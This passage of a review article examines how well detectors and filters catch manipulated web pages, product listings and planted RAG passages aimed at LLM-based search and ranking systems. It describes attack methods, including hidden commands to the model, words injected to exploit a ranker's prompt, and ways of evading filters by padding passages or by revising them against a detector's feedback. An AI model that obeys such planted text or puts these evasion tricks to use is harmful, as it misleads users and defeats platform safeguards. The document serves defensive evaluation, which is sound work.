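| AutoGEO, 12 rules | 28 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| AutoGEO, 6 rules | 62 | 92% | 89% | 92% |
| AutoGEO, 6 rules, stealthy | 72 | 82% | 92% | 88% |
| AutoGEO, 3 rules | 26 | 35% | 42% | 77% |
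| Style mix | 118 | 94% | 97% | 99% |
| Style mix, stealthy | 52 | 85% | 94% | 100% |
| Commands around an unchanged page | 24 | 21% | 75% | 100% |
| Human edits | 54 | 44% | 70% | 50% |

The stealth instruction told the LLM to avoid formulaic structure, excessive signs of optimisation and unnatural claims of authority. It lowered ModernBERT's recall by about ten percentage points and barely affected the other two detectors. Making fewer changes was more effective at avoiding detection. In a small sample of 26 pages where AutoGEO applied only three rules and kept at least 80% of the words, ModernBERT caught about a third and the word-frequency classifier caught fewer than half.

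ModernBERT also missed 19 of the 24 pages that had commands to the model before and after an unchanged text. These manipulations are among the easiest for a person to spot, and Gemini and Claude caught all of them without any training. A few added lines probably have little effect on how a classifier labels a long page when the rest is identical to an honest example. A platform that trains a classifier therefore still needs another way to detect such commands.

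Chu and colleagues don't report these figures for IPT. The nearest evidence comes from a version of the model that also predicts which family of methods produced a page. It correctly identified 33% of the human edits with ordinary training and 76% with IPT. It assigned 78% of the preference manipulation pages to the right family with ordinary training and 86% with IPT.

These results don't show how well the model recognises the lightest edits, because it treats all AutoGEO pages, including the stealthy ones, as one family. With IPT, it classified 166 of the 188 AutoGEO test pages correctly. The 22 it misclassified could include most of the 26 lightly edited pages or hardly any of them.

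### Attacks outside the training data

Chu and colleagues split the training and test data by query, which shows that the detector works on new topics. But all eight families appear in both sets, so the detector had already seen examples of every method in the test. A stricter test would leave one family out of training and test on it alone. When Alshaalan and Rodrigues did this with jailbreak prompts, their detector lost its advantage over a perplexity filter. In the 2023 benchmark, classifiers fell from near-perfect accuracy to chance on the same kind of test.

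IPT might do better than those classifiers, because it learns from several methods at once and the pairs teach it to ignore AI polishing. The style mix, meta-optimisation and the human edits all draw on similar lists of styles, so a new method that uses those styles would probably be easier to catch than one that works differently. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not guarantee similar performance on unseen strategies, and suggest adding new pairs as new methods appear.

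The honest examples also cover a narrow range of sites. The human-written pages come from Wikipedia and 13 other established sites, such as the BBC, *Nature* and the World Health Organization, and none is a shop's product listing. Small sellers' pages may resemble the optimised examples more closely than a BBC article does, so the detector could raise many more false alarms on them, as Tamber and Lin's classifier did on finance posts.

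Chu and colleagues note that a flagged page is not necessarily false or harmful. *Counter-GEO-Bench* (2026) tests defences against optimised pages that carry targeted misinformation, which are more dangerous, and reports that existing safeguards are largely ineffective.

No one has tested IPT against a writer who can query the detector and revise a page until it passes. The stealthy families come closest, but the LLMs that wrote them received only a general instruction and no feedback.

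Commercial operators change their text when circumstances change. In *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) mapped a network that publishes paid promotional articles on three Chinese content platforms, where AI assistants can find and cite them. In March 2026, a national television programme about consumer rights exposed a service of this kind, with ranked product lists as its main example. On Bilibili, the platform with the fullest records, the share of the network's paid articles with a ranking in the title fell from 50% in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026.

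One campaign, for a bicycle brand, kept publishing rankings until the end of August and then changed within days. In early September, 71 of its 80 articles took other forms. Many of them warned readers that rankings and AI answers were misleading, then presented the brand's "real" standing. A classifier trained on the earlier articles would probably have learned to look for rankings. The change may not have been an attempt to avoid detection, since Tang and colleagues could not rule out that clients had begun to order different articles.

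The accounts behind the articles changed less than the text. Of the 27 accounts that posted the bicycle brand's new articles, 16 had posted rankings for it in August. Tang and colleagues recommend that platforms screen accounts instead of single articles. Their rule flags accounts that promote several clients, copy titles from one another, or post about the same client within a day of at least two other accounts.

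This rule uses information that a writer can't remove by rewording a page, but the evidence that it avoids flagging honest accounts is weak. Among 72 accounts that an annotator checked by hand, the rule flagged 60 of the 65 that belonged to the network, but also five of the seven that did not.

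## Where does honest optimisation end and manipulation begin?

A detector's recall and false-positive rate depend on which texts the researchers labelled as manipulated, and researchers have labelled the same edits differently. One study treats an authority rewrite, which restates a page in a more confident tone, as permitted optimisation. Another treats it as manipulation, so a detector that lets the rewrite through would be correct under the first study's labels but would have missed a manipulated text under the second's.

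### Four labels for the same edit

Nimase and colleagues call authority rewriting "white-hat", the search industry's term for permitted optimisation, because the rewriting LLM has no access to the ranker. By that criterion, their single persuasive suffix should also be white-hat, since its writer had no access to the ranker and made only one attempt, but they list it as an adversarial attack.

Yu and colleagues sorted Aggarwal and colleagues' nine styles into two groups, and recorded the grouping before computing any results. They classed the five styles that invent or inflate content as manipulation: an authoritative tone, quotations, citations, statistics and extra keywords. They classed the other four (smoother prose, simpler language, unusual words and technical terms) as legitimate.

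Chu and colleagues label a page according to what the editor was asked to do. A page stays "clean" if an LLM only corrects its grammar and phrasing, but becomes "optimised" if the LLM smooths the prose as one of several strategies for gaining visibility. The resulting sentences may look much the same in both cases.

Li and colleagues call a rewrite an attack when somebody applies it maliciously. They can't observe malice in their experiments, so they label every rewritten page an attack and its original benign. A defence trained on these labels would also demote an honest seller who used the same rewriting tool.

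| Study | What decides the label | Authority rewrite | Smoother prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nimase and colleagues | The writer's access to the ranker | White-hat | White-hat |
| Yu and colleagues | Whether the style invents or inflates | Manipulation | Legitimate |
| Chu and colleagues | Whether the editor aimed at generative search | Optimised | Optimised, or clean if only polished |
| Li and colleagues | Whether the purpose is malicious | Attack if malicious | Attack if malicious |

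These choices can greatly change a detector's measured performance. Under Yu and colleagues' labels, their detector caught 18% of the manipulative rewrites on average and wrongly flagged 1.7% of the legitimate ones. If all nine rewriting styles counted as permitted optimisation, every flag would be a false positive, and the false-positive rate would be 10.7%.

Nimase and colleagues call some rewrites white-hat, yet they report the rank gain those rewrites keep after filtering as a weakness of the filters. That makes sense only if a platform would want to stop the rewrites.

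### Two sellers, one sentence

Suppose that two sellers of similar kettles each add this sentence to their listings:

> In our survey of 1,200 owners, 94% still used this kettle after five years.

The first seller ran the survey and the second made it up. Otherwise the listings are identical.

Intent doesn't distinguish the two sellers, because both added the sentence to rank higher. If the test condemned only intent to deceive, the platform would need to know whether the figure was false and whether the seller knew. Writing with the ranker in mind is also a poor sign of wrongdoing when platforms encourage it. Chu and colleagues note that Amazon tells sellers that understanding how its AI shopping assistant interprets product information can help them write more effective listings.

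Checking whether the claims are true gives the right answer here, since only the second seller lied. But that test doesn't work for a hidden instruction to rank the kettle first, which is neither true nor false, or for the claim that a blender is "the ultimate choice", which nobody can check.

Another test is whether the text addresses the ranker instead of the buyer. Nimase and colleagues asked their LLM judge roughly this question. The test works well for hidden instructions, but both kettle listings pass it, because a buyer would want to know how long a kettle lasts.

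The last candidate is relevance. Under this test, an edit is manipulative if it raises a page's rank without making the page a better answer to the query. Nimase and colleagues compared LLM rankers with a cross-encoder partly for this reason, and found that added statistics helped on the LLM rankers but not on the cross-encoder. If the cross-encoder is the measure of relevance, both sellers are manipulating the ranking, even though the true figure is useful to buyers. The team doesn't treat it as the authority, because it is a single model that can itself be manipulated, and leaves the question to future work with human judges. The tests can also conflict, as with the summary for LLMs, which gained more than any other edit on the cross-encoder although its intended reader is a machine.

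Only the truth test distinguishes the two sellers, and the platform can't apply it by reading the listings. A detector that sees only the text must give both listings the same score, so at any threshold it would flag both or neither. Over a set of such pairs, its recall on the invented statistics would equal its false-positive rate on the true ones, and its AUROC would be 0.5, however capable the model.

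This is consistent with the AUROC of 0.96 that Nimase and colleagues' judge achieved on added statistics. They compared rewritten descriptions with the originals, so the judge could succeed by recognising the kind of sentence the rewriting model adds. Their clean texts included no descriptions with a true statistic added in similar words. Invented figures may read differently from real ones on average, which would give a detector some advantage, but a careful writer can word a false claim like a true one.

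Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a critical survey of 45 studies, combines several of these ideas. An edit is acceptable only if it passes four tests:

1. The facts and their qualifications remain true.
2. Readers can verify the statistics, reviews and references.
3. The page informs the user and contains no hidden commands to the model.
4. The page discloses its commercial intent and does not invent faults in competitors.

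Li and colleagues cite Martinez for the view that optimisation and manipulation differ in intent, not in mechanism. But Martinez's survey separates them by the limits the writer respects, while accepting that both kinds of edit aim at visibility and work through the same text.

Most of the fluent edits in this field fail at least one test. The review that lifted the Gates hose to first place described a made-up customer and made-up failures of rival hoses. The authority rewrite of the kettle listing changed "about" to "just" and added unsupported praise. An edit can fail these tests even if it reads fluently or its writer had no access to the ranker.

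A platform can apply the third test just by reading the page. For the first it also needs the page's earlier version, for the second the source of each claim, and for the fourth knowledge of the seller and its rivals.

### Evidence from outside the text

A platform that stored each version of a page could see exactly what changed, such as "about" becoming "just" in the kettle listing. Publicly declared modification dates are a poor substitute. Chu and colleagues found a readable one on only 1,976 of 10,095 web pages, or about a fifth. Publishers set these dates themselves, and a date doesn't show what changed. Even a full history would show both sellers adding the survey sentence, but not which of them had invented it.

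A marketplace can check other claims against its own records. It knows a product's price, rating and number of reviews, so it could catch a listing that inflated them. The catalogue check that Yu and colleagues propose would also verify confident claims and statistics, and look for listings that claim an unusually wide range of uses or buyers for their category. This check could not settle the kettle case unless the marketplace had some record of how long owners keep their kettles.

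Chu and colleagues built an automatic audit of the sources that pages cite. It responds to a trick in which an operator publishes a false claim on one website and cites it from another. The link works and the cited page supports the claim, so a reader who follows the link finds nothing wrong.

The audit first runs their trained detector, then checks only the pages it flags. For each link on a flagged page, a program tests whether the cited page opens. An LLM, GLM 5.2, then uses the link's address to put the publisher in one of three tiers, from primary or strongly accountable authorities down to user-contributed sites and others with little editorial control. A fixed table combines the two results into a rating of high, medium or low verifiability. GLM 5.2 chose the right tier for 85% of 1,653 human-labelled links. Two human annotators agreed with each other on 80% of the links in the full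 set.

The team audited the 10,095 pages that ordinary Google Search and Google's Gemini model had returned for 1,000 real queries. The detector flagged 898 of them. Of the flagged pages, 489 cited at least one source, and 69% of their 6,663 citations received a low rating.

That figure is weaker evidence of manipulation than it looks. All but 33 of the low ratings came from the publisher's tier, so the rating mostly reflects what kind of site a page cites. Chu and colleagues state that the rating does not measure whether a claim is true or whether the cited source supports it. The audit also had no comparison group, because it covered only pages that the detector had flagged. Ordinary pages on the same topics may cite user-contributed sites just as often. The share of low ratings also varied with the search system, from 46% for flagged pages returned by Google Search to 74% for those returned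 by Gemini.

In the kettle example, the audit would probably give the two sellers' survey reports the same rating if each seller had published its report on its own, similar site. Outside evidence is most useful when it is hard to fake. An independent laboratory's report would help the first seller, because the second could get one only by finding a dishonest laboratory or forging a laboratory's website.

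### What human readers notice

In *All Eyes on the Ranker*, Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues (2026) tested whether users notice manipulation that a detector misses. They ran three workshops with 21 people, who examined search results from a copy of English Wikipedia.

In the last task, participants searched for "Tylenol", a brand of painkiller. The biography of a woman named Helen Keaney normally ranked 17th for this query, but the researchers had added "Tylenol", "relevant" and "true" to its title and preview text. The last two words exploit a weakness in the prompt of monoT5, the model that ranked the results, and the biography rose into the top five. The researchers showed only five results to make the odd one easier to spot.

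The participants accepted the ranking at first and questioned the biography only after the facilitators asked them several times to look more closely at individual results. Someone then wrote in a note that the preview text "reads strangely" and repeated the brand name.

The study is small and qualitative, and Rezk and colleagues don't report how many individuals noticed the edit. In earlier tasks, the participants had also seen monoT5 give better results than a keyword ranker, which probably made them more trusting. But the manipulation was crude, and a fluent claim about a product would be much harder for a reader to notice.

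People detect manipulation somewhat better when researchers ask them to look for it, although this depends on the kind of text. In Jin and colleagues' test of CORE, annotators recognised most of the appended reasoning passages as manipulated but few of the invented reviews. According to Nimase and colleagues, IDEM inserts connecting sentences designed to be hard for people and algorithms to notice.

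Rezk and colleagues' participants also wanted to know where the articles came from and how the system ranked them, and they wanted a way to report bad results. The result list offered none of these. One participant, who had worked in education, recalled teaching students to check who had published a website, after a page full of false claims about Nelson Mandela turned out to come from the Ku Klux Klan.

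### What search engines forbid

Google's spam policies for web search define spam as techniques that deceive users or manipulate its systems into featuring content prominently. Examples include "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". On May 15, 2026, Google clarified that the policies apply to all of Search, including AI-written answers. The update added no new rules for publishers, according to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026).

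The invented survey clearly falls under this definition because it deceives users. The true survey doesn't deceive anyone, but the definition also covers manipulation without deception, and one of its examples is an attempt to make Google's systems rank content highly. A literal reading could include the honest seller, who added the figure for that purpose. Google presumably doesn't mean to ban useful facts, but the definition leaves open where improving a page ends and manipulating the system begins.

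Chen and colleagues, who tested LLM search engines against link farms and keyword stuffing, define black-hat optimisation as manipulating rankings by breaking a search engine's rules, and legitimate optimisation as improving a site's structure, content and user experience. This distinction works for established tricks that everyone recognises as spam, but whether a persuasive rewrite counts as manipulation still depends on the search engine's rules.

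### The case for optimisation

Martinez defends optimisation because the best-supported advice to publishers would also help readers. That advice is to write relevant, complete, verifiable and clearly organised pages that search engines can retrieve. Figures should come with their date and source. The survey rates the evidence for using an authoritative tone as weak and unstable, and warns publishers not to confuse confidence with evidence.

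Martinez also warns that a strict filter against promotion may penalise small publishers who are only describing their products, while a loose one favours whoever can produce the most content. A platform should therefore judge a filter by its false positives and its effect on competition, as well as by how much manipulation it stops.

Li and colleagues see a danger even in rewrites that keep every fact, because the rewritten page can displace a better source from the answer. Martinez acknowledges part of this problem, since a page can gain a larger share of an answer only if other pages lose some of theirs. Martinez writes that nobody should recommend a technique without qualification if it helps when a tenth of publishers use it but does harm when all do.

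The disagreement is about whether better presentation of true facts should affect a ranking. Clear writing has some value to readers, so a platform that demoted every strategic rewrite would also demote real improvements. A rewrite that only sounds more certain doesn't help readers, but if it contains no false claim or hidden command, the problem lies at least as much in a ranker that rewards the tone as in the seller who adopts it.

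Martinez's remedies rely more on disclosure and procedure than on examining the text. Engines would disclose commercial relationships that could affect a recommendation and let publishers challenge incorrect attributions. A certificate could confirm that an edit preserves the facts, keeps the sources, adds no instructions to the model and leaves the text readable, but it would not guarantee a rank.

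This kind of certificate would distinguish the two kettle sellers only if the certifier asked for the survey data, which the first seller could provide and the second would have to forge. Honest sellers would then have to prove their claims, and this would be hardest for the small publishers that Martinez wants to protect.

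## How often would a deployed detector accuse honest pages?

A detector that wrongly flags one honest text in a hundred sounds safe, but honest texts usually far outnumber manipulated ones. A small percentage of the honest texts can therefore be a larger number than most of the manipulated ones. How often a flag is right depends on the detector's recall *R*, its false-positive rate *F*, and the base rate *π*, which is the share of all texts that are manipulated:

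share of flags that are correct = *πR* / (*πR* + (1 − *π*)*F*)

### From error rates to wrong accusations

SCI-Defense, Yu and colleagues' judge-based system, caught 89.6% of CORE's reasoning texts and flagged 1.2% of honest texts. If 1% of a marketplace's million listings carried manipulated text of this kind, the system would catch 8,960 of the 10,000 manipulated listings but also flag 11,880 of the 990,000 honest ones, so only 43% of its flags would be correct.

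| Share of listings manipulated | Correct flags | False flags | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 896 | 11,988 | 7% |
| 1% | 8,960 | 11,880 | 43% |
| 10% | 89,600 | 10,800 | 89% |

The number of false flags hardly changes between the rows. The platform usually doesn't know which row describes its catalogue, because it would need a reliable detector to find out.

The false-positive rate is estimated from 69 flags among 5,754 honest texts, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.9% to 1.6%. If 1% of listings are manipulated, the share of correct flags could therefore be anywhere from 36% to 52%.

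Even if SCI-Defense caught every manipulated listing, only 46% of its flags would be correct, up from 43%. For 90% to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. At that rate, the test would have produced about six false flags, too few to measure the rate well.

Loosening the threshold makes the problem worse. At 95.8% recall and a 2.5% false-positive rate, the system would catch another 620 of the 10,000 manipulated listings but flag another 12,870 honest ones, or about 21 for each extra manipulated listing caught.

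These figures are also for a kind of manipulation that SCI-Defense catches well. It flagged 2.1% of authority rewrites. If the 10,000 manipulated listings were all of that kind, it would find 210 of them and still flag 11,880 honest sellers, so fewer than 2% of its flags would be correct.

A false flag does little harm to a seller whose listing already ranked low. On 120 test queries, the detector flagged 1.6% of honest texts but pushed only six of 1,078 honest listings (0.6%) out of the top three. But buyers see many lists, and if false flags were spread evenly, about 11% of lists of ten honest products would contain at least one wrongly demoted product.

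### Thresholds do not carry over to new catalogues

The calculation assumes that the false-positive rate is the same in deployment as in testing. Nimase and colleagues checked this assumption for their single-question judge. They chose a threshold that flagged, on average, 5% of the original descriptions in four of their five datasets, then applied it to the fifth, leaving out each dataset in turn. They also tried a single threshold that flagged 5% of all 729 descriptions pooled together.

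| Dataset | Descriptions | Flagged, threshold from the other four datasets | Flagged, pooled threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest product set | 399 | 0% | 0.3% |
| Shortened product descriptions | 200 | 6.0% | 10.5% |
| Mixed products, books and articles | 60 | 0% | 1.7% |
| Four small product catalogues | 40 | 2.5% | 5.0% |
| Catalogues released with STS | 30 | 43% | 37% |

The judge flagged 13 of the 30 unedited descriptions in the STS catalogues, or 43%. With so few texts, the true rate could be between about 27% and 61%, but even 27% is more than five times the target. At 43%, the judge would wrongly flag more than 400,000 of a million honest marketplace listings.

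Pooling did not solve the problem, because the largest dataset supplies more than half of the descriptions and the judge gives them low scores, which lowers the shared threshold for the other datasets. The pooled threshold met its 5% target overall, but it flagged 11 of the 30 descriptions in the STS catalogues and one in the largest dataset.

A threshold can also be too lenient. Yu and colleagues' perplexity limit of 20,000, set on other data, missed most StealthRank suffixes. On StealthRank's product data, a limit of about 8,757 would have given a false-positive rate of 1%.

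Nimase and colleagues advise platforms to calibrate filters separately for each catalogue. This requires a sample of known honest texts from that catalogue. A platform can't replace that sample by flagging the highest-scoring 1% of its live catalogue. If 10% of the listings are manipulated, this would catch at most a tenth of them, even if the detector scored every manipulated text above every honest one.

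### When the AUROC holds up and the threshold fails

A platform can calibrate on the right catalogue and still lose its operating point when attackers change their text. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) tested this on filters for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers a question from retrieved documents. The attackers plant passages that support a false answer, and the filters screen each retrieved document before the model reads it.

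The experiment used four collections of 21,000 to 34,000 documents each, covering general knowledge, medicine, finance and law. Ten defences screened the same top ten documents for 40 test questions in each collection. Kumar and Sahaym used four published attacks and then edited the planted passages to remove features that might make them detectable.

One such feature was length. In the medical collection, the planted passages were shorter than the real documents, and a scorer the researchers had trained caught every one with no false positives. They then padded the passages to a normal length with ordinary sentences whose words they had shuffled. The scorer's AUROC fell only from 1.00 to 0.953, but at its deployed threshold it missed 98.6% of the planted passages, because it had learned to associate short documents with planted text. When the researchers removed document length from its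 inputs, it missed only 2.6%.

Resetting the threshold would recover some of the lost detections but flag more honest documents. With the threshold set for a 5% false-positive rate, the scorer missed 32.1% of the padded passages. If 1% of the documents in a collection were planted, only about 12% of the documents it flagged would be planted ones.

Another edit removed a feature that the attack itself had introduced, the target question that PoisonedRAG's code puts at the start of every planted passage. Kumar and Sahaym deleted only this question, and the search still retrieved 93% of the passages. RAGuard, a published filter that uses text predictability and similarity to the query, had missed 19% of them before the edit and missed 76% after it. Its AUROC fell from 0.953 to 0.758, so it also became worse at ranking planted passages above honest ones, which a new threshold could not have fixed.

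The study also compared the false-positive rate that each filter's designers aimed for with the rate it reached on the unmodified attack.

| Filter | Rate aimed for | Average over four collections | Lowest and highest collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 1% | 0.3% | 0% and 0.5% |
| RAGuard | 10% | 9.8% | 6.5% and 11.5% |
| DRS (unusual directions in document vectors) | 1% | 10.3% | 3.5% and 15.4% |
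| TrustRAG, first stage (groups of similar documents) | none stated | 24.4% | 1.4% and 66.5% |
| Contradictions between documents | none stated | 42.0% | 18.5% and 53.2% |

With the same fixed settings, TrustRAG's first stage removed 1.4% of the honest medical documents and two thirds of the honest financial ones. DRS sets its threshold using honest documents from each collection, but it still removed about ten times as many honest documents as intended.

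Calibration can also fail when it uses too few documents. In an earlier draft, Kumar and Sahaym calibrated DRS on 199 documents, fewer than the 384 numbers in each document's vector. That version aimed for a false-positive rate of 1% but blocked 94.5% of the honest medical documents. After they corrected the calibration, it blocked 3.5%.

Many published evaluations don't report how often a detector would flag honest pages. Kumar and Sahaym surveyed 21 evaluations of RAG defences, and 12 gave no false-positive rate at the deployed threshold.

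The study is small, its attacks plant false answers instead of promoting products, and the researchers rebuilt most of the published filters themselves. Its exact rates are therefore weak evidence about shopping or web rankers. The same mechanism should still affect ranking detectors, because they can also learn a side feature, such as the unusual length of CORE's texts.

### How many pages in live search are optimised?

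Chu and colleagues audited Google Search and Gemini results, and the trained detector flagged 898 of 10,095 pages (8.9%) as optimised for generative search, a broader category than manipulation. Nobody knows which of these pages are honest. The team fetched the pages at the end of July 2026 and could read only 72% of those on its list. Servers refused requests for more than half of the missing pages.

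The flagged share is not the share of optimised pages, because the detector misses some and wrongly flags others. If *p* is the flagged share, the base rate follows from the same quantities as before:

*π* = (*p* − *F*) / (*R* − *F*)

With the recall of 89% and the false-positive rate of 1.1% that the detector reached on page pairs for new queries, the corrected estimate is still 8.9%, because the missed pages and the false flags almost cancel out. The result depends heavily on the false-positive rate:

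| Assumed false-positive rate | Corrected share of optimised pages | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1% | 8.9% | 89% |
| 3.1% | 6.8% | 68% |
| 4.4% | 5.3% | 53% |
| 5.0% | 4.6% | 46% |
| 8.9% | 0% | 0% |

All these false-positive rates except the last are plausible. The 1.1% rate comes from three errors in 281 pages, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3.1%. In the main benchmark, the detector wrongly flagged 16 of the 360 unoptimised texts, or 4.4%. A third of those 360 texts were AI-written. At a 5% false-positive rate, more than half of the 898 flagged pages would be honest.

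Lower recall would raise the estimate. The 89% recall applies to the methods in the benchmark, and real publishers may edit more lightly. If the detector caught only half of the optimised pages and its false-positive rate was 1.1%, the corrected share would be 16%.

The detector appears to make few mistakes on established reference sites. It flagged none of 613 Wikipedia pages and none of 368 pages from five health sites, including the Cleveland Clinic and Britain's National Health Service. This was an easy test, because Wikipedia and one of the health sites had also supplied honest examples for the benchmark. The detector flagged 11 of 54 Amazon pages. Some of those may really be optimised, since sellers have more reason to do it, but the detector saw no human-written shop listings in training and may also be mistaking ordinary sales copy for optimisation.

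### Could AI-written pages explain the rise?

The detector flagged 7.0% of pages modified in 2024 (21 of 299), 12.8% of those modified in 2025 (74 of 578) and 16.4% of those modified in 2026 (105 of 642). The difference between 2024 and 2026 is too large to be chance, but growing optimisation may not be the cause. In the benchmark, the detector wrongly flagged 11.7% of honest AI-written pages and 0.8% of other honest pages. The flagged share would therefore rise as LLMs write more of the honest pages, even if nobody optimised more.

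Estimates of how much of the web is AI-written vary with what they count:

- Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* found signs of AI authorship on about one in ten .com pages, ten times the rate on .edu and .gov pages.
- *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimated that about one in four crawlable pages had AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, and that growth was accelerating.
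- Search Engine Journal reported figures from Ahrefs, a search-optimisation company, for pages in Google's top ten results in June 2026. On average, Ahrefs' detector attributed 27% to 31% of a page's text to AI, depending on the page's position.
- Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reported an analysis by the marketing agency Graphite, which found that about half of new online articles were primarily AI-generated and that the share had been flat for more than a year.

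The gap allows a rough test. The table shows the 2024 and 2026 figures corrected for the detector's 89% recall and the benchmark's two false-positive rates, under different assumptions about AI writing.

| Assumed AI-written share of honest pages | Optimised, 2024 | Optimised, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| None in either year | 7.0% | 17.6% |
| 10% in 2024, 30% in 2026 | 5.9% | 14.5% |
| None in 2024, 50% in 2026 | 7.0% | 12.2% |

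Even in the last row, which exaggerates the growth of AI writing, the optimised share rises by about five points. AI writing could explain the whole increase only if the AI-written share of honest pages had grown by more than 90 percentage points. If Graphite is right that the AI-written share of new articles has levelled off, AI writing can't explain much of the rise between 2025 and 2026 either.

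This test relies on 14 false flags among 120 articles, so the true false-flag rate for AI-written pages could be from 7% to 19%. At 19%, the extreme case in the last row would account for most of the rise. The benchmark's articles, which LLMs wrote from summaries of reputable pages, may also look less like optimised pages than commercial AI-written pages do.

The page dates weaken the evidence for an increase more than AI writing does. Only about a fifth of the pages had a usable modification date, and 682 of the 898 flagged pages had none. The detector was also run on every page as it stood in July 2026, so a page optimised in 2024 and updated in 2026 counts towards 2026. If publishers who optimise also update their pages more often, the same pattern would appear even if the rate of optimisation were steady. Chu and colleagues call the increase a descriptive trend and do not treat it as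 evidence of growing adoption.

### What should happen after a flag

Chu and colleagues intend their detector for transparency and risk analysis, not for automatic blocking or removal. SCI-Defense demotes flagged listings automatically. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that "a large catalogue would still see many false flags" and recommend notifying sellers, allowing appeals and having people review the flags.

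Kumar and Sahaym describe a rule that sends only uncertain cases to a reviewer. Let *p* be the probability that a text is manipulated, and count the harm of blocking an honest text as 1. If letting a manipulated text through does *ρ* times as much harm and a review costs *c*, the three options have these expected costs:

- Pass the text: *pρ*
- Block the text: 1 − *p*
- Send it to a reviewer: *c*

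The platform passes, blocks or reviews each text, choosing the option with the least expected harm. If wrongly passing a text and wrongly blocking one are equally harmful, and a review is a tenth as harmful, the platform passes texts with a probability of manipulation below 10%, blocks those above 90% and reviews the rest. The study's main experiments did not test the review option.

The rule works only if the probabilities are right for the catalogue where the detector runs. Kumar and Sahaym calibrated their scorer on data in which 34% of the documents were planted. In a catalogue where only 1% are planted, evidence that gave a probability of 90% in their data would give about 15%. A platform that didn't adjust the probabilities would block texts that the rule, with correct probabilities, would send to a reviewer.

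Reviewing everything would be expensive. At five minutes each, the 20,840 flags in the marketplace with 1% manipulated listings would take about 1,740 hours.

Appeals are more practical when a detector gives reasons for its decisions. A seller who learns that SCI-Defense's judge flagged comparative claims can point to the sentence and show that it states a fact. A classifier like the one Chu and colleagues trained returns only a score, so the seller has to guess what to contest.

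The same information also helps manipulators. In one of Kumar and Sahaym's experiments, an attacker replaced words in planted passages and learned only whether each version got through, with up to 500 tries per passage. This raised the share of passages that got past the researchers' own scorer from 3% to 97.7%. An explanation that names a device gives an attacker more information than a yes or no, so a platform would probably have to limit how often a seller can resubmit a flagged text.

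Human reviewers would not correct all the errors either. If they checked the 20,840 flags as accurately as Jin and colleagues' annotators, who judged 62.1% of CORE's reasoning texts and 12.0% of unedited texts to be manipulated, they would uphold about 5,560 correct flags and 1,430 false ones. The share of correct flags would rise from 43% to 80%, but the reviewers would wrongly clear about 3,400 manipulated listings. For invented reviews, which the annotators recognised far less often, the share would rise only from 45% to 55%.

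Real reviewers might do worse, because the honest texts a detector flags are the ones that most resemble manipulation. But they might do better if they could ask for evidence the detector doesn't have, such as purchase records for a review or the data behind a survey.

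## Can a platform blunt manipulation without identifying it?

A platform can avoid accusing anyone of manipulation by treating every page the same way. Yu and colleagues compared two such treatments with SCI-Defense, their system that flags persuasive listings and moves them to the bottom. The first, paraphrasing, uses an LLM to rewrite every listing in neutral wording before ranking. The second, truncation, cuts every description to 500 characters. The test used 240 CORE attacks on Amazon listings, 105 of which had moved their target into the top three.

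| | Paraphrasing | Truncation | SCI-Defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks blocked (of 105) | 98 | 104 | 104 |
| Attacked targets still in the top three | 7.9% | 5.0% | 0.4% |
| Honest listings altered or demoted | 100% | 100% | 1.6% |
| Honest listings pushed out of the top three | 4.0% | 4.5% | 0.6% |
| Average change in an honest listing's rank | 0.68 places | 0.82 places | 0.14 places |

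All three defences stopped nearly every attack, but the two general treatments, paraphrasing and truncation, harmed honest sellers much more than SCI-Defense did. The percentages understate this harm because they count all 1,078 honest listings, most of which were never in the top three. The 120 lists have only 360 top-three places, so paraphrasing displaced about 12% of the listings that held one, truncation about 13% and SCI-Defense about 2%.

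Truncation works because CORE adds its argument after the original description. The median honest listing has 1,240 characters, so the cut usually removes the whole argument, but it also removes more than half of a typical honest listing. A seller could respond by putting a short argument first. Tree search texts have at most 60 words and would fit within the limit, but Yu and colleagues did not test this.

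Neither treatment identifies the listing that contained the manipulation, so the platform can't warn the seller, and the seller can try again at no risk.

### Why the result reverses for single rewrites

Yu and colleagues also applied the defences to rewrites in a fixed style. Of 2,400 rewrites in the five styles they class as manipulative, 51 brought their target into the top three. Paraphrasing pushed 35 of these back out, truncation 30 and SCI-Defense only 10. Three of the styles (a confident tone, made-up numbers and extra keywords) produced 31 of the 51 successes. SCI-Defense blocked none of those 31, and its rubric has little to detect in such text.

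Paraphrasing can remove a confident tone without recognising it, but it also removes the benefits of better writing. Another 44 targets reached the top three after rewrites that changed only the style, which Yu and colleagues class as legitimate. Paraphrasing pushed 30 of them back out, truncation 25 and SCI-Defense none. Paraphrasing and truncation therefore reversed legitimate successes about as often as manipulative ones (68% and 69% for paraphrasing, 57% and 59% for truncation).

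Some of these gains were probably due to chance, since about 40 other targets dropped out of the top three after a manipulative rewrite. The count of 35 blocked rewrites therefore overstates how much manipulation paraphrasing prevented.

### GEO Defender: a retrained reranker and written advice

Li and colleagues built GEO Defender, a defence for generative search engines. It changes the reranker that picks five of ten candidate pages and adds instructions for the model that writes the answer. It learns from labelled examples of rewritten pages, but it doesn't flag pages when it runs.

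The reranker is Qwen3-Reranker-0.6B, a small open model that scores each page separately. The team kept its weights fixed and trained a small set of additional weights, called a LoRA adapter, to adjust the scores. Each training example contains an original page *o*, its rewritten version *a* and another relevant page *b*. The loss depends on how much the adapter changes each page's standing:

*r*(*d*) = log( *π*_new(*d*) / *π*_old(*d*) )

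ℓ(*x*, *a*) = −log *σ*(0.1 · (*r*(*x*) − *r*(*a*)))

*L* = 1.1 · ℓ(*o*, *a*) + 0.9 · ℓ(*b*, *a*) + 0.15 · (*r*(*o*) − *r*(*b*))²

Here *π* converts the scores of the ten candidates into shares that add up to 1, with the adapter (new) or without it (old), and *σ*(*u*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*u*)). The first term of *L* falls when the adapter favours the original over its rewrite. The second term falls when the adapter favours the other honest page over the rewrite, so the adapter also learns from unmatched pairs. The third term is zero when the adapter affects both honest pages equally, which preserves their order.

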